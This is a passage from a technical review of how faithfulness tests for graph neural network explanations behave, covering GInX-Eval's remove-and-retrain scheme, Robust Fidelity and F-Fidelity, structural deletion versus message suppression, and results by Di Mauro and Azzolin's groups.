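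Deleting the house's six edges lowers the output from 1 to 0, but so does deleting any other six, because only 19 edges remain. Keeping only the house gives 0, as does keeping only six other edges. The deletion and retention tests therefore don't distinguish the house from six irrelevant edges. In a sense the tests are right, since the model depends on the number of edges, but this dependence doesn't explain why this graph got the label "house" when others of the same size didn't.

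Zheng and colleagues show a similar failure on a real molecule. The annotated group scored 0.619 on the deletion test, where higher is better, and 0.627 on the retention test, where lower is better. An explanation that differed from it by ten edges did better on both, scoring 0.697 and −0.030. Some of the gap on the retention test may come from size, because a bigger fragment looks more like a molecule.

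Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, attribute part of the shift to how explainers switch edges off, usually by multiplying their messages by a number below 1. If 20 edges carry messages of equal size and a mask keeps six, the average squared size of the messages in the first layer falls to 30% of its original value. Later layers then start from smaller values and lose more. Removing a message that cancels another can instead make a node's value larger, but Luo and colleagues observed shrinkage in both GCNs and GINs, even when they kept exactly the annotated edges.

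On a dataset about counting rings in molecules, the normalised fall in the prediction was 0.57 when they kept only the annotated edges and 0.59 when they kept only random ones, so a retention test can hardly separate good explanations from bad ones there. They propose replacing the unwanted messages with random ones of the same length, which cut the two falls to 0.02 and 0.04. This keeps the model closer to the conditions it was trained on, but the gap between annotated and random edges is still only about 0.02.

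### How GInX-Eval works

Sara Hooker and colleagues had already tackled the same problem for image classifiers with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". *GInX-Eval* adapts it to graph classification:

1. Rank the edges of every training and test graph with the explanation method.
2. Remove the top 10% of edges from all the graphs.
3. Fine-tune the trained model on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
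5. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%.

The score after removing a share t of the edges is the error rate of the fine-tuned model:

GInX(t) = 1 − accuracy(t)

A higher score means that the removed edges carried more information that the model couldn't replace. A second score rewards rankings that do their damage early:

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) · (GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)), for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

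Suppose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.60 under each of two edge rankings. If the whole drop comes from removing the first 10% of edges, EdgeRank is 1 · 0.35 = 0.35. If it comes in the last step, when removal goes from 80% to 90% of edges, EdgeRank is 0.2 · 0.35 = 0.07.

The experiments covered six datasets, four real and two synthetic:

| Dataset | Graphs | What the model predicts | Share of edges annotated | GIN accuracy |
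|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 2,951 | Whether a molecule is mutagenic | 3.9% | 0.907 |
| Benzene | 12,000 | Whether it has a benzene ring | 17.5% | 0.999 |
| BBBP | 2,039 | Whether it can enter the brain from the blood | None | 0.835 |
| MNISTbin | 14,780 | Whether a handwritten digit is 0 or 1 | 23.5% | 0.995 |
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 | House or cycle | 21.6% | 0.988 |
| BA-HouseGrid | 2,000 | Houses or grids | 6.5% | 1.000 |

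Three artificial rankings serve as controls. "Truth" puts the annotated edges first, "Inverse" puts them last, and "Random" shuffles all the edges.

The Inverse ranking is a good check for distribution shift because removing unannotated edges should do no harm if the model uses the annotated ones. On BA-HouseGrid, accuracy fell under all three rankings without fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, it stayed constant under Inverse, dropped sharply under Truth once 10% of the edges were removed, and began to drop under Random after 20%. The drop under Inverse without fine-tuning therefore came from the unfamiliar graphs. The same comparison on MUTAG gave a similar result.

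This is stronger evidence against the usual tests than the paper's other argument, which is that Inverse scored best on them for MNISTbin. The team evaluated the controls on their full masks but cut every explanation method down to its top ten edges. Inverse's full mask keeps about three quarters of an MNISTbin graph, so it isn't surprising that the prediction barely changes.

### Gradient methods against random edges

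Random removal did more damage than removal guided by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, PGExplainer or RCExplainer, which looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction. For a fair comparison, the study used one removal level per dataset, slightly above the share of annotated edges, or 30% for BBBP. At those levels, the gradient methods and occlusion had the lowest scores on every dataset except Benzene. They also had poor EdgeRank scores. GNNExplainer was competitive with Random and Truth, although it had done worse than the gradient methods and occlusion on the tests without fine-tuning.

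The main text names Grad-CAM and integrated gradients and otherwise refers to "gradient-based methods". The appendix also names plain saliency among the methods that capture the less informative edges, but it does so when discussing soft removal, which leaves the edges in the graph and sets their weights to 0. The results so far use hard removal, which takes the edges out of the graph.

In these models, soft removal doesn't stop messages from passing along the edges. The GIN adds a transformed version of the edge weight to the neighbour's numbers, so an edge with weight 0 still delivers those numbers. The GAT adds a term for the edge to its attention scores, so a weight of 0 doesn't block the message either. As expected, soft removal changed the scores by only about 0.01 on most datasets, compared with about 0.1 for hard removal. The statement about plain saliency therefore rests on small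 differences in a test that doesn't really remove the edges.

It's also unclear exactly which gradient the test used. The paper cites Baldassarre and Azizpour, who squared the gradients, but gives no formula for turning them into edge scores. The comparison of node and edge gradients above showed how much this choice can matter.

### What the comparison can't tell apart

Truth did about as well as Random on every annotated dataset except Benzene. The team explains that a random selection includes some annotated edges, and that the annotated edges are correlated with others, so removing a few of either can be enough to hurt the model. Tying with Random on those datasets therefore doesn't show that a method has failed, since Truth, which is correct by construction, did about the same.

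There was also little room for differences. Removing half the edges at random lowered accuracy on MUTAG only to 85%, and on MNISTbin no removal changed the score by more than a few hundredths. Truth's order is also arbitrary once all the annotated edges are removed, which on MUTAG happens before the first 10% of edges are gone.

Scoring below random edges is stronger evidence of a bad ranking, but the fine-tuned model may instead have learned to use other edges. For example, the model from the first section relies on a carbon–chlorine bond and nearly ignores the nitro group. If most mutagenic molecules have both, removing every carbon–chlorine bond and fine-tuning will teach the model to use the nitro group. Accuracy hardly changes, so the bond gets a poor score even though the original model depended on it. The score measures how much information remains in the data after the edges are removed,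 which matches the original model's reliance on them only when no other edges provide the same information.

Removing edges can also reveal the label. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem, which Yao Rong and colleagues had identified in ROAR. Suppose a method always selects carbon–nitrogen bonds in molecules that the model classifies as mutagenic and carbon–oxygen bonds in the others. A retrained model can infer the class from which kind of bond is missing, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation looks worthless. Random removal can't leak the label this way.

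The results in *NICE* also count against the idea that saliency selects worse edges than chance. For a GIN tested on eight sets of molecules, saliency matched the annotated edges better than random scores did on six. Its AUC was 0.85 for mutagenicity and 0.64 for benzene rings, compared with 0.55 and 0.52 for random scores. These AUCs measure plausibility, and *NICE* and *GInX-Eval* trained different models. But on datasets of the same two kinds, *GInX-Eval* found that the annotated edges carry information the model needs, so removing the top edges from a method that finds more of them should hurt the retrained model more than removing random edges.

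### How a faithful ranking can lose to random edges

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point to a further cause, which they call the sign issue. If edges are ranked by signed scores and removed from the top down, the edges that are evidence against the class are removed last, and a retrained model can learn from them.

The coloured neighbours make this easy to see, because edge gradients are exactly faithful there. Suppose half the nodes have three red neighbours, one blue and two grey, and the other half have three blue, one red and two grey. The label is the majority colour. Now remove four of each node's six edges and retrain:

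| Ranking | Edges left at a "red" node | Best possible accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | One blue, one grey | 100% |
| Random | Any two | 73% |
| Absolute gradient | Two grey | 50% |

Removing the top edges of the signed ranking leaves every "red" node with a blue neighbour and every "blue" node with a red one, so the retrained model only needs to learn the reverse of the original rule. Since higher accuracy after retraining counts against an explanation, a perfectly faithful signed ranking scores worse than random edges. Removing the top edges by absolute value cuts off all coloured neighbours, so the retrained model does no better than chance.

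Cai and colleagues tested the idea on images. Hooker and colleagues had reported that many popular methods did no better than random under ROAR, and Cai and colleagues found the same for plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They then reversed the procedure, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. The accuracies after retraining, in percent, were:

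| Dataset | What the retrained model sees | Random | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lowest-ranked 10% (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | Highest-ranked 10% (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR10 | Lowest-ranked 10% | 63.3 | 74.1 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR10 | Highest-ranked 10% | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.9 |
| STL10 | Lowest-ranked 10% | 60.2 | 62.2 | 60.7 |
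| STL10 | Highest-ranked 10% | 60.2 | 60.4 | 72.0 |

On MNIST and CIFAR10, the pixels at both ends of a signed ranking are more informative than random pixels, as expected from the sign issue. But plain gradients recover much less than integrated gradients, and on STL10 the top pixels from plain gradients are no better than random ones.

Cai and colleagues also tried a version that takes less compute, which keeps the top pixels and fine-tunes only the model's last layer, the one that maps its internal features to classes. This stays closer to the original model because the layers that extract the features don't change. With 10% of the pixels left, integrated gradients reached an accuracy of 96.5% on MNIST, 31.6% on CIFAR10 and 36.3% on STL10, compared with 59.2%, 19.8% and 19.2% for plain gradients and 32.9%, 19.1% and 15.3% for random pixels.

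Part of the case for these new schemes is circular. Cai and colleagues have theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to do best, and they count it in a scheme's favour when that happens. The schemes don't guarantee that result, though. Under the last-layer version, integrated gradients were almost indistinguishable from random on Swin Transformer, a larger image model.

It is uncertain how far this applies to *GInX-Eval*. Occlusion and integrated gradients produce signed scores, so the sign issue could explain their poor results. It can't explain the saliency result if the code squared the gradients. Rerunning the graph experiment with absolute scores, and with the top edges kept instead of removed, would help settle this.

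### Smaller removals instead of retraining

Robust Fidelity, from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper, leaves the model alone and makes the cuts smaller. With S again standing for the explanation, it changes the two standard tests to

robust deletion score = p(G) − average of p(G without a random 10% of S)

robust retention score = p(G) − average of p(S plus a random 90% of the other edges)

The averages are over 50 random draws, and the shares of edges deleted and added back can be changed. Deleting all of S and adding back none of the other edges reproduces the ordinary tests. Deleting nothing and adding everything back avoids distribution shift but gives every explanation a score of 0.

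To check the scores, Zheng and colleagues damaged the annotated motifs by increasing amounts, leaving out some of the correct edges and adding wrong ones. They then computed the rank correlation between each score and the amount of damage. For the deletion test, the correlation should be −1, since more damage should lower the score.

| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, robust | GIN, ordinary | GIN, robust |
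|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The robust version orders the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases, where the ordinary test often fails. For the GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions get the order exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this task, but the model classified 97% of the test nodes correctly, so it may have used something other than the planted grids. In that case the annotated motif is the wrong standard for judging the explanations, and the same doubt applies to the other cases.

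Small removals also give low scores to edges that can substitute for each other. When either of two edges is enough for the prediction, as in the earlier example, deleting both lowers the output by 1. If each edge is deleted with a probability of 0.1, both are deleted only 1% of the time, so the robust deletion score is 0.01. In general, a small explanation's robust deletion score is roughly 0.1 times the sum of its edges' occlusion scores. The test therefore favours rankings by occlusion, and rankings by edge gradient to the extent that the gradient approximates occlusion.

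F-Fidelity, from the same group, fine-tunes a copy of the model once on inputs with a random share of their elements missing, up to a limit β. The test then never removes more than a share β of an input's elements. For a graph of 60 edges and β = 0.1, the limit is six edges, so a test that would normally delete half of a 20-edge explanation deletes six edges instead of ten. Because the fine-tuning doesn't depend on any explanation, it can't leak the label through the pattern of removals, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation method.

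The copy may still rely on different evidence from the original, because training with bonds missing at random rewards it for using the nitro group when the chlorine bond is gone. This effect should be weaker than in ROAR, which removes the chlorine bond from every molecule that has one.

Zheng and colleagues ran their main tests of F-Fidelity on images, time series and text. They took explanations from established methods, including integrated gradients, and added increasing amounts of noise, so they knew in advance how the explanations should rank. The correlation for the deletion test should again be −1. On CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM explanations, it was 0.81 for the ordinary version, 0.20 for Robust Fidelity, −0.60 for F-Fidelity and 0.99 for ROAR, which ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. On the text datasets, the ordinary test worked as well as the others because those models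 stayed accurate when words were missing. Zheng and colleagues recommend first measuring how fast a model's accuracy falls as random parts of the input are removed, and using F-Fidelity if it falls quickly.

These experiments test the scores rather than the explainers. The Robust Fidelity experiments use damaged motifs instead of the output of real methods, so they don't show where edge gradients would rank among GNN explainers. They suggest, though, that the ranking could be quite different from the one in *GInX-Eval*.

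F-Fidelity can also help choose N, the number of top edges in the explanation. Suppose six of a graph's 30 edges matter equally and the rest hardly matter, and the test deletes half of the explanation but never more than three edges. With the top four edges, it deletes two important ones. With the top six, it deletes three. With the top 12, it still deletes three, but on average only 1.5 of them are important. The score therefore peaks at N = 6. Zheng and colleagues prove that such a peak marks the size of the most influential group, provided that the edges fall into clear tiers of importance and the ranking comes from Shapley values, which average an element's effect over all subsets of the others. An edge gradient measures an edge's effect only in the full graph, so the proof doesn't cover gradient rankings.

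## Two ways to remove an edge

The deletion and retention tests above all remove edges, which can be done in two ways. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph, such as node degrees and attention coefficients. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero and leaves the degrees and coefficients unchanged. Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges for each type of removal and scored every ranking under both. In most GCNs and GATs, which ranking looked more faithful depended on the type of removal used in the test.

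### Averaging three messages

If the node that received messages of 3, 1 and −2 from a, b and c averages them instead of adding them, its output is 2/3. Structurally deleting the edge from c leaves two messages, which average 2. Suppressing c's message leaves three messages, one of them 0, which average 4/3.

An edge weight can also enter the calculation in two places. If it enters before normalisation, it counts in the number by which the node divides:

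Φ = (3ω_a + ω_b − 2ω_c) / (ω_a + ω_b + ω_c)

If it enters after normalisation, the node always divides by 3:

Φ = (3ω_a + ω_b − 2ω_c) / 3

| Edge from | Gradient, weight before normalisation | Fall after structural deletion | Gradient, weight after normalisation | Fall after message suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/9 | 7/6 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1/9 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| c | −8/9 | −4/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 |

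The edge from c has the largest absolute gradient if the weight is applied before normalisation, and the edge from a has the largest if it is applied after. Both gradients are correct, but the first measures how far a message is from the average, while the second measures the message itself.

The gradient taken after normalisation equals the effect of suppressing the message. The gradient taken before normalisation ranks edges in the same order as the effects of deleting them, but it is too small by a fraction 1/n, where n is the number of messages. The error is a third with three messages, and it is largest at nodes with few edges.

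Both removals rank the edges a, b, c by signed value. The two rankings always agree at a single averaging node, because subtracting the average from every message doesn't change their order. The sign of an individual score can still change. In the GAT example from the first section, node a receives 0.12 · 2 + 0.88 · 5 ≈ 4.64 from b and c. Suppressing b's message lowers this to 4.40, but deleting the edge a–b raises it to 5, because c then gets the whole coefficient. The edge therefore counts as evidence for a high output when its message is suppressed, and as evidence against one when it is deleted.

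### Where software puts the weight

In the widely used library PyTorch Geometric, the GCN layer computes each node's degree by summing edge weights (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gcn_conv*), so a gradient with respect to those weights estimates the effect of structural deletion. The library's explainers instead multiply each finished message by an edge mask (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*), which corresponds to message suppression.

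The GCN layer in DGL, another library, counts degrees on the unweighted graph and applies the edge weights to the messages. According to its documentation, this is "NOT equivalent" to the weighted version in the original GCN paper, and DGL has a separate function that normalises the weights first. Two people who both report differentiating a GCN's output with respect to its edge weights may therefore have computed 7/9 and 1 for the same edge.

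*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) gives two reasons to mask messages rather than delete edges. A GNN trained on nodes with many edges may become unstable when most of them disappear, and many edges may be "superfluous for all purposes other than normalization". The paper's method, GraphMask, keeps every edge and replaces the unneeded messages with a learned vector, so the explanation leaves out edges that matter only for normalization.

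It can also be reasonable to include such edges. Suppose a model averages over three red neighbours with value 1 each, one blue neighbour with value −1 and two grey ones with value 0. The output is 1/3. Deleting a grey edge raises it to 0.4, while suppressing its message leaves the output unchanged. Deletion therefore suits someone who wants to know what the model would predict without that edge, while suppression suits someone tracing which neighbours supplied the information.

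Di Mauro and colleagues don't consider either kind of removal correct in general. Both cause distribution shift. Deleting bonds can produce impossible molecules, and suppressing messages can produce internal values that never occurred in training, such as attention coefficients that effectively add up to less than 1. For a chemist looking at a subgraph of bonds, structural deletion seems the more natural meaning of removing an edge.

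### When the two removals agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two removals give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions. Adding zero messages must not change how a node combines its messages, and the coefficient on a message must not depend on which other edges exist. The proof goes layer by layer:

1. Neither removal touches the node features, so all nodes start with the same values in both versions.
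2. If the node values agree before a layer, each remaining edge carries the same message in both versions.
3. Each of these messages has the same coefficient, since coefficients don't depend on the edges that are gone.
4. The suppressed messages are zeros and add nothing, so every node ends the layer with the same value in both versions.
5. The same holds for the next layer, and so on to the last. Neither removal takes out nodes, so pooling gives the same output.

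GIN meets both conditions because it sums messages with coefficients of 1. GCN and GAT fail the second condition, and a plain average fails the first because zeros count in its denominator. On small untrained models, the largest difference in a logit was 0 for GIN and for GraphSAGE with sums, 0.41 for GraphSAGE with averages, 0.61 for GCN and 0.72 for GATv2.

Step 5 fails if a retention test keeps only the nodes at the ends of the selected edges, because pooling then covers fewer nodes. The result also assumes that a weight of 0 removes an edge's message, which wasn't true of the GIN in *GInX-Eval*.

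For layers that add up weighted messages, the difference in the first layer comes entirely from the edges that stay:

difference = Σ (new coefficient − old coefficient) · message, over the remaining edges

In the averaging example, deleting the edge from c raises the coefficients of the other two messages from 1/3 to 1/2, so the outputs of the two removals, 2 and 4/3, differ by (1/2 − 1/3) · (3 + 1) = 2/3. If the two remaining messages were 3 and −3, they would cancel, and both removals would give the same output even though the coefficients still change. In a GCN, deleting an edge also changes the coefficients on messages that its endpoints send to other nodes.

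### Scoring each ranking under both removals

Applying the edge weight before or after normalisation can give different rankings by signed gradient when the top N edges are chosen across several nodes. Suppose a model adds the outputs of two averaging nodes, one receiving messages of 10, 9 and 8 and the other receiving 3 and 0. With the weight applied before normalisation, the edge carrying 3 has the largest gradient, 0.75. With the weight applied after, the edge carrying 10 has the largest, 3.33.

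| Weight used for the ranking | Top edge carries | Fall after structural deletion | Fall after message suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After normalisation | 10 | 0.5 | 3.33 |

Each ranking wins under the removal that matches it. Di Mauro and colleagues tested how often this happens in trained models:

1. Compute integrated gradients for every arc with the weight before normalisation or attention, and rank the arcs by signed score. This gives the structural ranking.
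2. Do the same with the weight on the finished message. This gives the message ranking.
3. Remove up to half of the arcs in each ranking, from the top down, once by structural deletion and once by message suppression, and take the area under the curve of the fall in the predicted class's logit.

This produces four areas per graph, which give two leads. The structural lead is the structural ranking's area minus the message ranking's, both measured under structural deletion. The message lead is the message ranking's area minus the structural ranking's, both measured under message suppression. In the small example, the leads are 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and 3.33 − 1.5 = 1.83. If both leads are positive, each ranking has the larger area under its own removal method. If only their sum is positive, the same ranking has the larger area under both methods, but the size of the gap depends on the method.

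The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets, four of them synthetic, in 22 combinations of dataset and architecture, nine of them with GIN. For each combination, the team trained 40 models, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. The classifiers for Tox21, a set of toxicity measurements, were barely better than guessing, and excluding them left eight combinations with GCN and three with GATv2.

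The GINs served as a check on the code, since the proof says that the removals must agree there. They did on all nine datasets, to within 0.00001 of a logit. The other 11 combinations gave these leads:

| Dataset | Model | Structural lead | Message lead | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| SPMotif | GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.497 |
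| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| BACE | GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| Reddit-Binary | GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 |
| MUTAG | GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| BACE | GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |

The sum is positive in ten of the 11 combinations, and in those ten it is positive for all ten seeds. In nine combinations, each ranking did better under its own removal. The areas cover removals from 0% to 50%, so dividing them by 0.5 gives the average difference in logits. The structural lead averages almost one logit for the GCN on BACE and about a quarter of a logit for the GATv2 on MUTAG.

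Both exceptions are GCNs on synthetic data, and in both, the message ranking did better under both removals. In Synth-Dist, where the task is to tell whether two planted houses are close together or far apart, it did much better under message suppression and slightly better under structural deletion. On BA-2Motifs, the sum fell from 0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four, and its overall average was within the margin of error of zero. The team had named BA-2Motifs as one of three primary cases before analysing the full experiment, so one of the three primary tests failed.

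Integrated gradients may be partly responsible for the exceptions. If a node averages its own value with those of ten neighbours and all ten edge weights rise together from 0 to 1, about 55% of the total change happens before the weights reach 0.1. So when the weight is applied before normalisation, the scores depend heavily on what the model does on a nearly empty graph, which may be a poor guide to the effect of deleting the first 10% of the arcs. This could also help explain why some models needed as many as 6,400 steps for the scores to add up properly.

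### Outputs, arcs and GNNExplainer

The combinations that showed the effect varied with the output measured. The sum of the leads was reliably positive in ten combinations for the logit, nine for the margin and ten for the probability. Each ranking did better than the other under its own removal method in nine, eight and nine combinations, respectively. With the GCN on SPMotif, the effect was clear for the logit but not for the margin or the probability. On BA-2Motifs, it appeared only for the probability.

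The pattern was stronger when the team scored whole edges instead of arcs, adding the scores of an edge's two arcs and removing both together. Each ranking then won under its own removal in all 11 combinations, including the two earlier exceptions. This version is also closer to how people use explanations, since a chemist looks at whole bonds.

They also tried GNNExplainer, applying its mask either before normalisation or to the finished message. Each mask scored best under its own removal method in only four of the 11 combinations, all of them on molecules. When they kept a message mask's ranking fixed and changed only the removal method, the logit score was clearly different in seven of the 11. Message suppression gave the higher score in five of these, and structural deletion in two.

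This is weaker evidence than the results for integrated gradients, because restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often produced a quite different ranking. Running it for up to 1,600 rounds instead of 100 didn't fix this. Di Mauro and colleagues treat this part as exploratory. The instability fits with He and Mishne's finding that the masks lose most of the information about gradient size.

### Do the results apply to plain edge gradients?

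Di Mauro and colleagues tested integrated gradients, so applying their result to plain edge gradients is an inference. It is reasonable because the averaging examples above use plain gradients and show the same dependence on where the weight enters. Nerini and colleagues also found that signed gradients did almost as well as integrated gradients on two-layer GCNs and GATs, though the two may not agree in a five-layer network.

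The size of the effect could differ. Add a self-loop to the averaging node and give it a value of 0, so that it averages 0, 3, 1 and −2 and outputs 0.5. With the weight before normalisation, the two methods compare as follows:

| Edge from | Plain gradient | Integrated gradient | Fall after structural deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.63 | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| b | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| c | −0.63 | −1.07 | −0.83 |

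Deleting the edge from a changes the output by the same amount as deleting the edge from c. The plain gradient scores the two edges equally, while integrated gradients score the edge from a higher. Plain gradients could therefore match the effect of their own kind of edge removal even more closely than integrated gradients do, at least for the first few edges. Testing this would take little new code, since PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.CaptumExplainer* offers saliency and integrated gradients through the same interface.

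### Faithfulness scores are not interchangeable

Choosing how to remove an edge is one case of a more general problem that Azzolin and colleagues described in 2025. They treat a faithfulness score as a combination of two choices: which changes to the graph the test allows, and how it measures the change in output. They prove that, for some models and graphs, allowing a different set of changes can move an explanation's score by as much as the scale permits.

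In an experiment on synthetic graphs, explanations from three networks were scored for how sufficient they were, with higher scores being better. A test that only deleted random edges gave 82 to a network called LECI and 84 to one called GSAT. A test that could also replace the rest of the graph with part of another graph gave them 81 and 78. The order changed, but the gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than this experiment.

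They also found that the deletion test can't show that an explanation is too large if the extra edges are irrelevant. Suppose a one-layer GNN labels the first node in a long chain, so only the edge touching that node matters. An explanation with just this edge gets the same deletion score as one with the whole chain, because removing either cuts the node off from its neighbour. Robust Fidelity, which deletes each edge in the explanation with a fixed probability, has the same problem.

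Azzolin and colleagues' remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation, based on the average graph size in the dataset. If the explanation is padded with unimportant edges, these deletions are less likely to remove one that matters. Expanding GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% raised the robust deletion score from 18 to 21 but lowered Azzolin and colleagues' score from 54 to 34.

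They also prove a limit on how faithful any small explanation can be. GIN is designed to give different neighbourhoods different node values, a property called injectivity. If a network is fully injective, no edge within its reach is completely irrelevant. Under the strictest standard, changing anything outside the explanation must have no effect, and changing anything inside it must have one. The only explanation of a fully injective network that meets this standard is every edge within reach. For graph classification this is the whole graph, whatever the model has learned. The top N edges of such a model can only be faithful to some degree, which depends on the test.

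### Good scores for explanations that don't explain

Azzolin led a second paper in 2026, *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, about networks in two parts. One part selects a subgraph as the explanation, and the other predicts the label from that subgraph alone. This design seems to guarantee faithfulness, but the selector can encode the label in its choice of subgraph. Suppose each graph has red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The selector can count the colours, then output the green node for "no" and the violet node for "yes". The second part then reads the label from the node's colour. The predictions are always right, but the explanation is a node that appears in every graph and has nothing to do with the label.

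The paper deliberately trained three kinds of network to do this and measured how many of the bad explanations each faithfulness test rejected. On the coloured graphs, an ordinary retention test rejected between 12% and 32%, depending on the network, and the robust version rejected at most 11%. On MUTAG, the deletion test rejected only about 5%. Bad explanations also appeared without such training. One network that learned the coloured task normally, with 98.9% accuracy, also highlighted green and violet nodes.

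An ordinary GNN has no selector, so edge gradients can't carry a hidden signal in this way. But one reason the tests failed applies to edge gradients too. If only the green node remains, the model still predicts "no" because, with no red or blue nodes, blue doesn't outnumber red. The explanation passes the retention test because "no" is the default prediction. With any ordinary GNN that has a default class, even irrelevant edges can get a perfect retention score on graphs in that class.

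The paper proposes a stricter test that keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in the output. In the green-node example, adding back a few blue nodes changes the model's answer, which shows that the explanation is bad. With 50 tries per graph, this test rejected about half of the bad explanations on the coloured graphs and at least 94% on MUTAG. It can also reject good explanations, since some of the partial graphs are unlike anything in the training data. Unlike the test that deletes a fixed number of edges, it can't detect irrelevant edges in an otherwise sufficient explanation.
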